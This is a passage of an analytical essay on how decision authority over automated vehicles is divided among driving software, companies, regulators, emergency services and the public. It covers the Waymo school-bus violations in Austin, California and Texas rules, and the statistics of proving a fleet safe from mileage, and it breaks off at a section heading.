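In *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026), a doctoral thesis written at Delft University of Technology, Suryana tries to provide a way to measure whether a car "responds to human reasons". A regulator could hardly test for this without such a measure.

In the main simulation, a car follows a slow cyclist on a narrow road and can overtake only by entering the oncoming lane, which the rules forbid. Suryana gives each party a score that starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the car neglects that party's reasons. The cyclist's comfort score falls once the car has spent more than five seconds within eight metres. The driver's score for efficient travel falls after ten seconds stuck within 12 metres of the cyclist. A policymaker's score falls when the car leaves its lane. A supervisory layer watches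 the scores and makes the car plan a new path if, for any party s,

R_s < τ_s

R_s is the party's current score and τ_s is a threshold, set at 0.7 for everyone.

Without this layer, the car followed the rules, crawled behind the cyclist in stops and starts, and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With it, the driver's score fell below the threshold after 11.5 seconds. The planner then temporarily reduced the penalty for using the other lane, and the car overtook the cyclist and reached its goal after 18 seconds. The policymaker's score fell during the manoeuvre and recovered afterwards.

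This shows that engineers can add a measure of tracking to an existing planner without rebuilding it, and can see afterwards which score made the car change its plan. Whether the car was right to overtake remains open. The driver's impatience led the car to break the traffic rules, and the policymaker had a score but could not veto the overtaking. Suryana acknowledges that the trigger detects a conflict but doesn't resolve it.

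A second simulation compares possible paths by weighting each party's reasons, with a term that discourages giving any party a weight of zero. Small changes in the weights could switch the car from one manoeuvre to another, so whoever sets the weights has much of the authority over overtaking.

There may also be no correct weights. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that reasons weighed against each other don't always favour one action, which is a problem for both tracking and tracing. Waiting behind the cyclist and overtaking carefully may both be reasonable. A scoring formula will nearly always pick one, which can make an open choice look like the result of a calculation. Although this is a difficulty for dividing authority, it is also an argument for it, because when reasons don't settle a choice, it matters more that the person or body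 making it is entitled to do so.

Suryana also studied tracing, with less encouraging results. In a driving simulator, participants tried two ways of sharing control. Under traded control, the driver and the car took turns steering. Under haptic shared control, both steered through the same wheel, and the driver could feel the car's corrections. With haptic shared control, participants felt more in control, said they understood the car better, and reacted faster, but they did not feel more responsible. In interviews, drivers of partly automated cars said they felt less responsible in quiet traffic and more responsible when the road seemed dangerous.

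Most of the simulator participants were students or academics, many with little experience of automated vehicles, and neither study involved driverless taxis. Still, the findings suggest that a company can't meet the tracing condition just by naming a responsible person. One proposition Suryana defended with the thesis is that nobody will ever hear the statement "This system is fully under meaningful human control".

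### Simplify the road or narrow the job

If a driving model isn't good enough for a decision its developer wants it to make, the developer can still reduce the risk by simplifying the environment or narrowing the AI's job, the two methods Yu and colleagues describe.

Using the first lever might mean keeping self-driving cars on motorways and off busy streets, or limiting an aircraft to airports and routes that its training data cover. Infrastructure owners can also use it by separating streams of traffic that would otherwise cross. A designer might use the second by relying on an operator or a separate safety monitor to step in.

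Simplifying the environment limits the service to fewer places. Yu and colleagues admit that narrowing the AI's job defeats the purpose of a product meant to act on its own. It also often leaves the hard part to a human, and a person who deals only with emergencies goes from having almost nothing to do to a heavy workload under stress. Yu and colleagues also note that systems with mixed control have the hazards of human operation and of automation, plus new ones from the interaction between the two. They don't conclude that mixed systems are more dangerous overall, but a designer who divides authority has to manage all these hazards.

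### Who decides what in a robotaxi fleet

The table applies these ideas to five decisions in a hypothetical robotaxi fleet. For each decision, it shows how much time there is, whether anyone can undo it, what information it needs and how many people it affects. It then lists who proposes the action, who checks it and who can veto it.

| Decision | Time available | Can anyone undo it? | Information needed | People affected | Proposes | Checks | Can veto |
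|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Under a second | Usually, unless another car hits the taxi | Nearby positions and speeds | A few | Driving model or onboard checker | Safety team, afterwards | Nobody |
| Passing a stopped bus | Minutes while waiting, seconds once moving | Only before pulling out | Oncoming traffic, people near the bus, traffic law | Dozens | Driving model | Onboard checker | Checker at any time; remote assistant while the taxi waits |
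| Leaving the operational design domain: starting the fallback | Seconds to minutes | Yes, once conditions improve | Weather, sensor quality, safe places to stop | A few per taxi | Driving system | Separate monitor of the limits | Nobody |
| Suspending service | Minutes to hours | Yes, but passengers may be stranded | Faults across the fleet, weather, local emergencies | Thousands | Monitoring software or any employee | Control-room staff | Duty manager |
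| Releasing software | Days to weeks | The code yes, injuries no | Test results, simulations, road data | Everyone near any of the taxis | Development team | Separate safety team | Named safety executive; regulator if the law requires approval |

Neither the driving model nor the checker can veto emergency braking, because there is no time for a veto. If both had to agree before braking, a delay or missed detection by either one could cause the taxi to hit a pedestrian. Either can therefore brake alone, which means accepting some needless stops.

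The remote assistant can veto passing a bus only until the taxi pulls out. The assistant can study the scene while the taxi waits, but once the taxi is in the oncoming lane, an order to stop could leave it stopped there. Even before then, the veto's usefulness depends on delays in the radio link and the number of taxis per assistant.

When fog takes a taxi outside its operational design domain, nobody can veto the fallback to a safe stop, because the people most likely to want a veto are under commercial pressure. A manager with 200 passengers to deliver has a reason to underestimate the fog. The manager can still choose between safe stopping places.

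Software release is the slowest decision in the table, and it has the most influence on the fastest one. If engineers reduce the minimum gap to cyclists by 20 centimetres, they determine thousands of later braking and steering decisions that the vehicle will make without human involvement. Humans therefore exercise most of their authority over split-second driving weeks earlier, and the safety executive who approves the release must understand what the change will do. The safety team must also be independent in practice. If it reports to the same manager as the developers and faces the same launch date, pressure to meet that date can compromise both the proposed change and the safety review.

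### Operators in German and British law

Germany divided authority in a similar way when it amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021. Under the amended Act, a car may drive without a human driver in an area approved by the authorities. A technical supervisor, who must be a natural person, can deactivate the car and approve certain manoeuvres, but doesn't have to watch it constantly.

If the taxi could pass the stopped delivery van only by breaking a traffic rule, such as the ban on crossing a solid line, it would first have to put itself in a safe state. It would then propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The supervisor could permit the exception by approving the manoeuvre or specifying one, but the taxi would have to refuse a specified manoeuvre that endangered anyone.

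The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility between organisations. An authorised self-driving entity, typically the manufacturer or developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. If nobody on board is in a position to take over, the Act calls the trip a no-user-in-charge journey, and a licensed operator must oversee it and deal with any problems. Roughly, the authorised entity is responsible if a taxi runs a red light, and the operator has to deal with a taxi that breaks down across a junction. One company could hold both roles. In 2025 the government set a target of bringing the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

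Germany's law makes it easy to identify a person, but a supervisor who sees only what the car sends could become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. A British licensed operator controls staffing, training and equipment, so it is better able to fulfil its responsibility. However, licensing a company doesn't guarantee that anyone there both understands the system and feels responsible for it, as the tracing condition requires.

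### Signals, trains and airspace

Network-level AI mostly recommends, and it acts mainly in simulations. Sabir, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems*, surveyed research up to August 2026 on transport systems built around foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. They sort the systems by authority:

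- A0: the system has no authority to act.
- A1: it recommends, and a person or another system carries out the action.
- A2: it carries out limited actions that someone has delegated to it.
- A3: it acts repeatedly within a defined set of conditions.

The survey includes two traffic-signal systems that act. One of them, LLMLight, uses the latest traffic conditions to choose which movements get a green light next, but only in a simulator. Another research system only advises on conflicts and priorities at junctions, and its developers tested it on fixed data. On real streets, Google's Green Light project recommends new signal timings, and city engineers decide whether to use them.

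A system called Virtual Traffic Police shows how a city could divide the work. After an unforeseen event, such as a crash that blocks a junction, the AI changes the settings of the ordinary signal controllers, which keep running the lights. Its developers have tested this only in simulation. On a real street, the voltage monitor in the roadside cabinet could still prevent conflicting green lights, whatever settings the AI chose.

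Rail dispatching software also mainly recommends. Leyli-abadi and colleagues (2025) describe an automatic dispatching assistant at the German railway company Deutsche Bahn, part of an effort to find better routes faster when trains run late. The air traffic tools in the same paper also advise people, who make the decisions. But in simulators such as Flatland, the learned agents themselves reroute the trains.

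Leyli-abadi and colleagues distinguish three ways for people and AI to work together. The AI can prepare options while a human carries them out, both can decide and act in parallel, or the AI can perform whole tasks that a human combines and directs. They say that no single division suits every case. In an example from the power grid, a tool called GridOptions shows operators several plans for relieving an overloaded line, with the advantages and drawbacks of each. The same approach could help train dispatchers, since a plan is easier to reject when another is ready.

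There is little evidence for giving these agents more authority. Of the 42 systems or families of systems in the survey, 14 changed a later decision in response to what happened in traffic. Researchers had tested only one of those 14 in a controlled real-world trial, and none of the 42 in sustained routine service. The survey relies on public reports in English and probably misses much industry testing, so these numbers are weak evidence about commercial robotaxis. They do suggest that a city shouldn't let a chatbot-style agent run its junctions unsupervised on the basis of simulator results.

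Sabir and colleagues recommend that such agents interpret reports, explain options and coordinate other software. Verified specialist systems or accountable people would keep control of the hard limits, the fallback and the final decision. A separate monitor should be able to reject the agent's actions, because an agent that checks its plan with the same reasoning that produced it may repeat its mistake.

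### When the boundaries blur

Critics object that a real emergency can fall under several rows of the table at once. Suppose the taxi is waiting behind a stopped bus when smoke starts pouring out of it and passengers run into the road. The taxi may need to pass the bus to get clear. The remote assistant can veto passing the bus but can't veto an emergency manoeuvre, and this may be both. The smoke is also blinding the cameras, which puts the taxi outside its operational design domain, and ten more taxis are on their way to the same street, so somebody should suspend service there. Within seconds, four rows apply, and two parties may give contradictory orders or each assume that the other is in charge.

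Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept part of this objection. They expect the boundaries of a moral operational design domain to "remain blurred" because people disagree about moral questions and can't put numbers on everything that matters. They conclude that humans must decide when the system should cross those boundaries. A remote assistant can make that decision while the taxi is standing still, but not if a passenger from the bus runs in front of it while it is moving.

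A better reply is to allocate authority in emergencies by the time available rather than the type of event. If someone will be hurt before a human can respond, the machine acts, whether the event counts as passing a bus or avoiding a fire. Once the taxi has stopped safely, a human decides what it does next. Engineers can estimate how soon the harm would occur and how long a human would take to respond, so this boundary is much clearer than the one between "overtaking" and "emergency".

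One weakness of this approach is that the machine's estimate of the available time determines who decides. A model that hasn't detected the running passenger will calculate that there is plenty of time and wait for the remote assistant, who may not have noticed the passenger either. The onboard checker therefore needs its own time estimate, preferably based on a different sensor, and the power to act on it.

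A fleet could also let many people stop a taxi but only one person restart it. If their orders conflicted, the taxi would stop. This works well for trains, but a taxi that stops beside a burning bus may trap its passengers or block the fire engine, so someone also needs clear authority to move it.

The objection is harder to answer when the automation fails. In the most automated arrangement that Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe, a fault returns the system to a lower level of automation, where people can intervene in fine detail. The human then gets the most work at the worst moment, after perhaps an hour with little to do. Dividing authority differently can't solve this, because the outcome depends on whether that person is alert, well informed and free to respond.

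Giving all authority to one model or one person would avoid the boundary problem, but would force that model or person to make decisions it can't make well. When authority is divided, a fleet operator can at least find the gaps before an emergency by rehearsing overlapping failures, such as losing the radio link while a taxi waits for permission to pass a bus. If the taxi's software is waiting for the remote assistant while the assistant believes the taxi has already started its fallback, the rehearsal has revealed a decision that no one is responsible for.

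## The view that cities, emergency services and the public need authority too

Supporters of public authority want some people outside the company that runs an automated fleet to be able to stop the fleet, redirect it or keep it off certain streets. For example, a fire crew at a burning bus may need an automated taxi out of the way at once. The crew doesn't work for the taxi company, so it needs its own way to give an order, however well the company has divided authority among its staff and software.

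Their argument starts from consent. A passenger accepts the risk of a driverless car by getting in, but a child at a bus stop has no such choice. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators, cites a Berkeley survey in which 72.5% of riders trusted the cars' safety, compared with 51% of pedestrians and cyclists in San Francisco. Part of that gap arises because people who distrust the cars don't ride in them, though they still have to share the street with them.

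Outsiders also know things the company doesn't, such as when the school buses run or which street the fire engines need, and they don't lose fares when the cars stop.

### The Austin school buses

Every US state requires drivers in both directions to stop for a school bus that is loading children on a two-lane road without a median. In Austin, Texas, the school district's buses carry cameras that record drivers who don't. In autumn 2025 the cameras repeatedly recorded Waymo's driverless taxis failing to stop, and the district's police ticketed the company each time.

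On 5 November Waymo assured Austin ISD that software updates were in place. The district's lawyers replied on 20 November with *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). They counted 19 illegal passings of school buses since the school year began, about 1.5 a week, including five after Waymo's assurance. In one, a taxi drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

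Waymo refused. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, said the company "disagreed with our risk assessment" (FOX 7 Austin, *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*).

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, was already investigating Waymo. Its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that a Waymo car in Atlanta had stopped for a bus in September and then driven round it, close to the children getting off. Four days after the Austin letter, Topka, a director at NHTSA, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025) whether it had stopped operating at the requested times or planned to, and whether it would file a recall.

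On 10 December, Waymo told NHTSA of a recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A software recall doesn't take cars off the road, and Waymo had already installed the update. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* gives the installation date as 17 November, so some of the school bus passings in the district's letter may have happened before the update was complete.

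That can't explain the later violations. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January. In the January case, a remote assistant wrongly told the car that the bus had no active signals. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports another violation on 25 March.

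In November 2026 NHTSA opened a second inquiry, into whether the recall had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus ticket since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). That is encouraging, although the period includes the summer holidays.

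### Waymo's reasons

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in a statement quoted by Blad (2026) in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that Waymo's cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week. He added that none of the incidents involved a collision and that the cars do better around buses than human drivers. The safety engineer Phil Koopman disagrees. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he roughly estimates that Waymo broke the school-bus rules perhaps ten times as often as people do.

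Austin's tickets don't settle the disagreement. By January, Waymo had received 24 of more than 7,000 tickets, or about one in 300. That is worse than average only if Waymo's cars made up less than one in 300 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, and that share can't be calculated from the ticket count.

Pickford instead compared Waymo with human drivers who had been ticketed. About 98% of the people who got a ticket in the first semester did not get a second, so a ticket usually corrected the driver, but Waymo's software went on making the same mistake for months. The comparison is slightly unfair to Waymo, whose tickets come from a whole fleet, though the cars run the same software and so in a sense are one driver.

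National figures support Waymo's view that the danger was small. Blad cites an estimate that US drivers illegally pass school buses 42 million times a year. According to NHTSA, other vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses from 2014 to 2023, fewer than four a year. Even if illegal passing caused all those deaths, that would be about one death per 12 million illegal passings. But the risk varies widely, and a car that drives on while a child is in the road is much more dangerous than one that passes an empty kerb.

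The district can accept this estimate and still object. The law doesn't let a human driver with a clean record pass a stopped school bus just because the risk is low. Waymo also had options between full service and none; Koopman suggests that it could have put safety drivers in the cars or used online tracking to avoid the buses. Waymo may have judged the risk correctly, but no one else had a say in the decision.

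### Who may decide in Texas

The district could issue tickets, and Waymo paid them on time. The city could do little more, because Texas has barred cities from regulating automated vehicles since 2017, as The Texas Tribune (2026) reports. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which was also investigating, can only recommend changes. Mark MacCarthy of the Brookings Institution told Blad that federal law covers vehicle safety rather than driver conduct, which leaves computerised drivers to the states. Texas did not yet require a permit for them.

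Since 28 May 2026, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* (2025) has required companies to have authorisation from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to run a commercial driverless service. To get it, a company must state in writing that its cars can obey traffic law, among other things, and give the state a plan for how emergency crews should deal with them.

The department can restrict or suspend a company whose vehicle endangers the public, which the law defines as having caused or being likely to cause serious bodily injury. It must first tell the company what is wrong and allow a reasonable period to correct it. If the company appeals and no hearing takes place within 60 days, the restriction lapses. The department can, however, suspend a company immediately for out-of-date paperwork.

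This law might not have helped the school district. TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* warns that the department is unlikely to act in cases below the threshold of serious injury. A lawyer could argue that passing a bus while children cross is likely to injure a child eventually, but Waymo could reply with the national figures. The law also forbids state agencies from discriminating against automated vehicles in road use, so even a statewide rule that kept only driverless cars away from school buses might be unlawful.

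Koopman proposes a system closer to the points on a driving licence. Repeated dangerous violations would automatically force a company to suspend service, or to stop operating in the conditions where its cars keep failing. The number of points would still be a political choice, but the company would know it in advance and could not overrule it.

### Orders from the street

California gives outsiders more authority. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, partly to implement AB 1777, a 2024 state law. The rules provide several tools, some of which depend more on the company's cooperation than others.

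One is the emergency exclusion zone. A local emergency official marks an area on a digital map and sends it electronically to the companies. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that within two minutes of receiving the message, a company must direct its fleet to leave the area, and that no more cars may enter until the incident is over. The deadline applies to the company's instruction, so a car stuck in traffic may leave later. A company that ignores a zone can lose its permit. The zones are only for emergencies, so they don't cover routine events such as the daily school run.

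A police officer at the scene can direct a car by waving or shouting, but only if the car can interpret the signal. Austin has logged 230 problems with automated vehicles since 2023, including some in which cars did not follow an officer's directions. California's rules give responders a way to reach a human. Each company must have a dedicated emergency phone line and a device in or on the car for talking to its remote staff. Someone who knows the car's situation must answer within 30 seconds and be able to stop the car. During San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, one dispatcher's call to Waymo was on hold for 53 minutes.

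Manual override removes even that wait, but it requires a steering wheel. After a gunman shot 18 people in central Austin on 1 March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance, whose driver had to find another route. Within two minutes of arriving, a police officer got into the car and drove it into a parking garage, without needing help from Waymo's software or staff. Officials said the delay had not significantly affected the emergency response. In July NHTSA warned robotaxi companies to stop obstructing emergency crews and wanted changes by the end of the month, as KLVI AM 560's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026) reports.

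Tickets work more slowly. A California police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue the manufacturer a "notice of noncompliance". This power takes effect on 1 January 2026 according to the legislators' paper, but on 1 July according to Gadget Review's *California Cops Can Finally Ticket Driverless Cars*. The officer leaves the notice in the car, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to pass it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer marks it as urgent. The police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the DMV may depend on the manufacturer to report the violation.

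The notice carries no set penalty. In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, Koopman said that a fine of a few hundred dollars means little to a large company anyway, and that keeping count might be enough if the count has consequences.

Those consequences would come through the permit. Before April 2026, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. When cars from Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, blocked emergency crews in August 2023, the DMV so negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in Cruise's fleet. The DMV can now limit a fleet's size, area, weather, speed and hours of operation, or require a person on board. The Austin schools wanted a limit on hours. This power belongs to the state, so a California city that wants a lasting restriction still has to ask the state for one. In January 2023, for example, San Francisco's transport authority cited emergency calls about stalled cars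 when it asked another state agency to reject Waymo's request for citywide commercial service.

A state's actions can also have effects beyond its borders. In November 2026, Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides in every market after two incidents led California regulators to step in (Weaver, 2026, *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets*).

### What a passenger can do

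A passenger may notice something the car has missed, such as floodwater ahead or a companion having a heart attack. In a car without driving controls, the passenger can usually press a stop button or call remote staff.

A stop button can work in two ways. It can signal the driving system to end the trip, and the system then picks a place to stop and may drive on for a minute to find one. If the system has mistaken floodwater for a wet road, the passenger is relying on the software that made the mistake. Alternatively, the button can apply the brakes directly. This works even when the software is wrong, but a frightened passenger could stop the car on a railway crossing. Neither design lets the passenger steer, or move a stationary car away from a fire.

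On 30 July 2026, NHTSA allowed Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, to charge for rides in a vehicle with no steering wheel. Zoox still needed state and local approval, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). It had been giving free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco since 2025. In June, NHTSA had also proposed a rule that would let robotaxis operate without brake pedals, but the rule was still pending when the agency approved Zoox.

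NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, argues that the old standards assumed a human driver because nobody in the 1970s or 1980s imagined a car without one. Peter Kurdock of the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objected that Zoox had offered promises but no data showing that its vehicles could operate safely.

There are reasonable arguments for removing the brake pedal, but removing a car's controls also affects police and emergency crews. A passenger facing backwards can't judge when to brake, and sudden braking can cause a rear-end crash. Waymo says blind people are among those who benefit most from its service, and a brake pedal would be little use to them. But if a vehicle without a steering wheel blocks an ambulance, a police officer can't get in and drive it away, so the emergency crew depends on the company's software, its remote staff or a tow truck. Austin's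 police now face this problem too, because Tesla's Cybercab operates there.

### Fitting the street to the car

When an automated car handles a street badly, the company can change the car or others can adapt to it. In Austin, Waymo collected data in December 2025 on the light patterns of the school district's buses so that its software could recognise them better. In Atlanta, public employees adapted to the cars, as the school district told its bus drivers to take extra care when they saw a Waymo near a stop.

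Public bodies could also require buses to send a radio signal when loading children, and traffic lights to transmit their colour. These signals would give a car's checker information that didn't come through the driving model's cameras. But they would cost money, and a failed transmitter could be dangerous if cars relied on it. Changing the crossing rules would be cheaper for the companies. A law allowing people to cross only at marked crossings would make the cars' task easier, but everyone on foot would lose some freedom for the sake of a service they might not use.

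Cities usually manage their own streets and signals, but states decide much of how automated vehicles may use them. The Texas law lets the state's Public Safety Commission exempt automated vehicles from a particular traffic law if it finds no risk to public safety. California's DMV generally bars driverless heavy trucks from local roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, unless they are on a direct route between places such as depots and distribution centres. Neither rule gives residents a vote on how these vehicles may use their street.

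Monitoring is one useful power that local bodies have without needing a state's permission. Koopman points out that most of the school-bus reports came from Austin because its buses had enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depended on someone witnessing a violation. A district without cameras could have the same problem and no evidence of it.

### The case against outside control

The companies first complain that rules are inconsistent. In *Written Testimony*, Peña (2026) warned the US Senate that a "fragmented landscape of state regulations" creates uncertainty and slows investment. City rules would make this worse, since a taxi may cross several city boundaries in one trip.

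The complaint is fair for vehicle design, because manufacturers can't build a different car for each suburb. It is weaker for driving rules, because automated cars already have to follow laws that vary by state, such as whether drivers must stop for a school bus on the far side of a median. A state could also set one format for exclusion messages and let each city decide when to send them.

People can misuse a power to stop cars. In 2023 activists in San Francisco immobilised driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. A formal power could be abused more subtly, for example by a mayor who keeps declaring emergencies to protect local taxi drivers. Legislators can limit this by restricting who may send an order, making each order expire and publishing a record of all orders. California's zones already last only as long as the incident.

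Hacking is a more serious worry because a single forged message could affect a whole fleet. Since 2018, California has required automated vehicles to meet industry standards on cyberattacks, but no standard makes a break-in impossible. Designers can reduce the damage by limiting what a message can do. If messages can only close an area, a forged one will disrupt traffic but can't steer a car into anyone. A command that stops cars where they are is riskier, since an attacker could use it to block every route to a hospital.

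The companies' best argument is that delaying a safer driver also hurts people. Peña testified that Waymo's cars are involved in a fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers over the same distance. If that is right, and human drivers have an injury crash every 250,000 miles, then a pause at school-bus hours that moved 100,000 miles of travel a week from Waymo to human drivers would cause about one extra injury crash every three weeks. The 250,000 and 100,000 figures are only illustrative. The people hurt in those extra crashes would be as real as a child at a bus stop, even though nobody could tell which injuries the pause had caused.

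The same calculation supports narrow restrictions over broad ones. If Waymo only had to avoid streets where a bus was loading, and human drivers took over 1% of those miles as a result, the increase would fall to about one extra crash in six years. An authority that can set such a limit has less reason to demand that the whole fleet stop.

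## Can a driving record show that one system is safe enough?

Waymo argues against pausing its cars because they crash less than people do, and Tesla cites its own record to support letting one network decide alone. If enough miles could prove a car safe, the number of components that agreed on each manoeuvre would matter much less. A fleet can collect that proof fairly quickly for common kinds of crash, but proof about deaths takes far longer because they are so rare.

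### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death. Its true death rate may still be well above zero, because the fleet may have been lucky. If deaths happen independently at an average rate of λ per mile, the probability of none in n miles is

P(0) = e^(−λn)

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the clean record, statisticians usually look for the rate at which so much luck would occur only 5% of the time:

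e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If no events occur in n miles, the 95% upper bound on the event rate per mile is about three divided by n (the rule of three).

In the first half of 2026, an estimated 1.02 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. At that rate, a fleet would have to drive about 294 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse than the average driver. Human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance. One death in the fleet would raise the requirement to about 465 million miles. To show that it kills at most a fifth as often as human drivers do, the fleet would need nearly 1.5 billion miles without a death.

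Injuries are much more common than deaths, so it takes far fewer miles to compare injury rates. If human drivers have about four injury crashes per million miles, a fleet can show that it matches them by driving 750,000 miles without one. But a good record on injuries doesn't guarantee a good record on deaths. A car that never tailgates will avoid many small crashes, but it may still make a rare mistake that eventually kills a child, such as driving past a school bus while it is loading.

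### The aircraft standard

Aircraft software has to meet a much stricter target. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would fail on average once every ten billion hours, or about 1.1 million years. Engineers testing ten copies at once would wait an average of about 114,000 years for the first failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait about 114 years. They would also need more than one failure to estimate the failure rate well.

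To try to save time, engineers could test a program, fix each bug as it appears, and use the falling failure rate to predict how often the next version will fail. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of running.

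Multiplying the failure rates of separate programs doesn't show that the combined system is safe enough either. Suppose three separately written programs each fail once in a million runs, and the majority decides. If they failed independently, the majority would be wrong about three times in a trillion runs. However, Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Engineers would have to test the combined system for as long as before to show that joint failures are rare enough. The same problem arises if a company multiplies the failure rate of a driving model by that of its checker.

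Cars are an easier case. At an assumed average speed of 20 mph, the US road death rate is about one per five million hours of driving, roughly 2,000 times the failure rate in the aircraft example. Butler and Finelli would class that as "moderate reliability", where testing can still give answers. Their argument therefore doesn't rule out using mileage to show that a driverless car kills no more often than human drivers do. The argument would apply if the public came to expect cars to be as reliable as flight controls. Waymo's whole driverless record is about 14 million hours at the same assumed speed, and a system that failed at the aircraft rate would average one failure in about 700 times that many hours.

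### New software, old miles

The rule of three also assumes that the same system drove every mile. Once engineers repair a program, they can't treat the old version's test results as results for the new one, which is why Butler and Finelli had to consider extrapolation. In conventional software, an engineer can sometimes show that a change affects only one module. But retraining a neural network can change any of its weights, so an update meant to improve how it drives near school buses might also change how it passes cyclists.

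A hypothetical fleet drives five million miles a week and installs new software every eight weeks. Each version drives 40 million miles, over which average human drivers would cause about 0.4 deaths. The company would have to keep one version for more than a year without a death before it could show, by the rule of three, that the version was no worse than a human.

Waymo pools the miles from all its releases in its public safety statistics. It points out that most of these miles are recent and that researchers pool data on other technology too, such as different manufacturers' versions of automatic emergency braking. Pooling is a reasonable way to judge whether Waymo's service has reduced crashes so far. The pooled record is also decent evidence that the company's way of developing and testing software keeps producing good versions, but it is weaker evidence about a newly installed version.

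For new releases, Waymo relies on other tests, including simulation. In one study, it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of each driver. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Engineers can repeat such a test on every release, whereas they can't drive 271 million miles each time. But the results are reliable only if the simulation is accurate.

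### What Waymo reports

Waymo's newest comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts crashes regardless of fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
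| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

The intervals in the last column come from a Poisson calculation on Waymo's rounded figures and treat the human rate as exact. The first interval is wide because it depends on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected from human drivers. All three intervals are far from zero, so chance can't explain the difference. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% less frequent, and those that injured cyclists were 86% less frequent.

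The intervals don't cover errors in the human benchmark, which Waymo's researchers constructed. They took police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles from the areas where Waymo operates, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. They also raised the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that last adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

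It is harder to decide which humans to compare the cars with. The benchmark includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers, and people in old cars without modern safety features. To address the difference in vehicle age, Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the general population of vehicles, and 90% fewer than the newest human-driven ones. Nobody has good figures for how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so it is hard to calculate a comparable crash rate for them.

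Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because, it says, it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Its figures for crashes causing "serious injury or worse" include fatal ones, so there can have been at most about three fatal crashes, leaving aside any for which Waymo couldn't get a police report. If human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over the same distance, an equally dangerous fleet would have three or fewer by chance about 15% of the time.

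Waymo also chose the method and supplied the mileage. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier version of the analysis, published in a peer-reviewed journal and covering 56.7 million miles. Waymo lets anyone download the data behind the current version, so outsiders can check the calculation, but it would take a separate study to check whether the benchmark is fair.

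### An outside count

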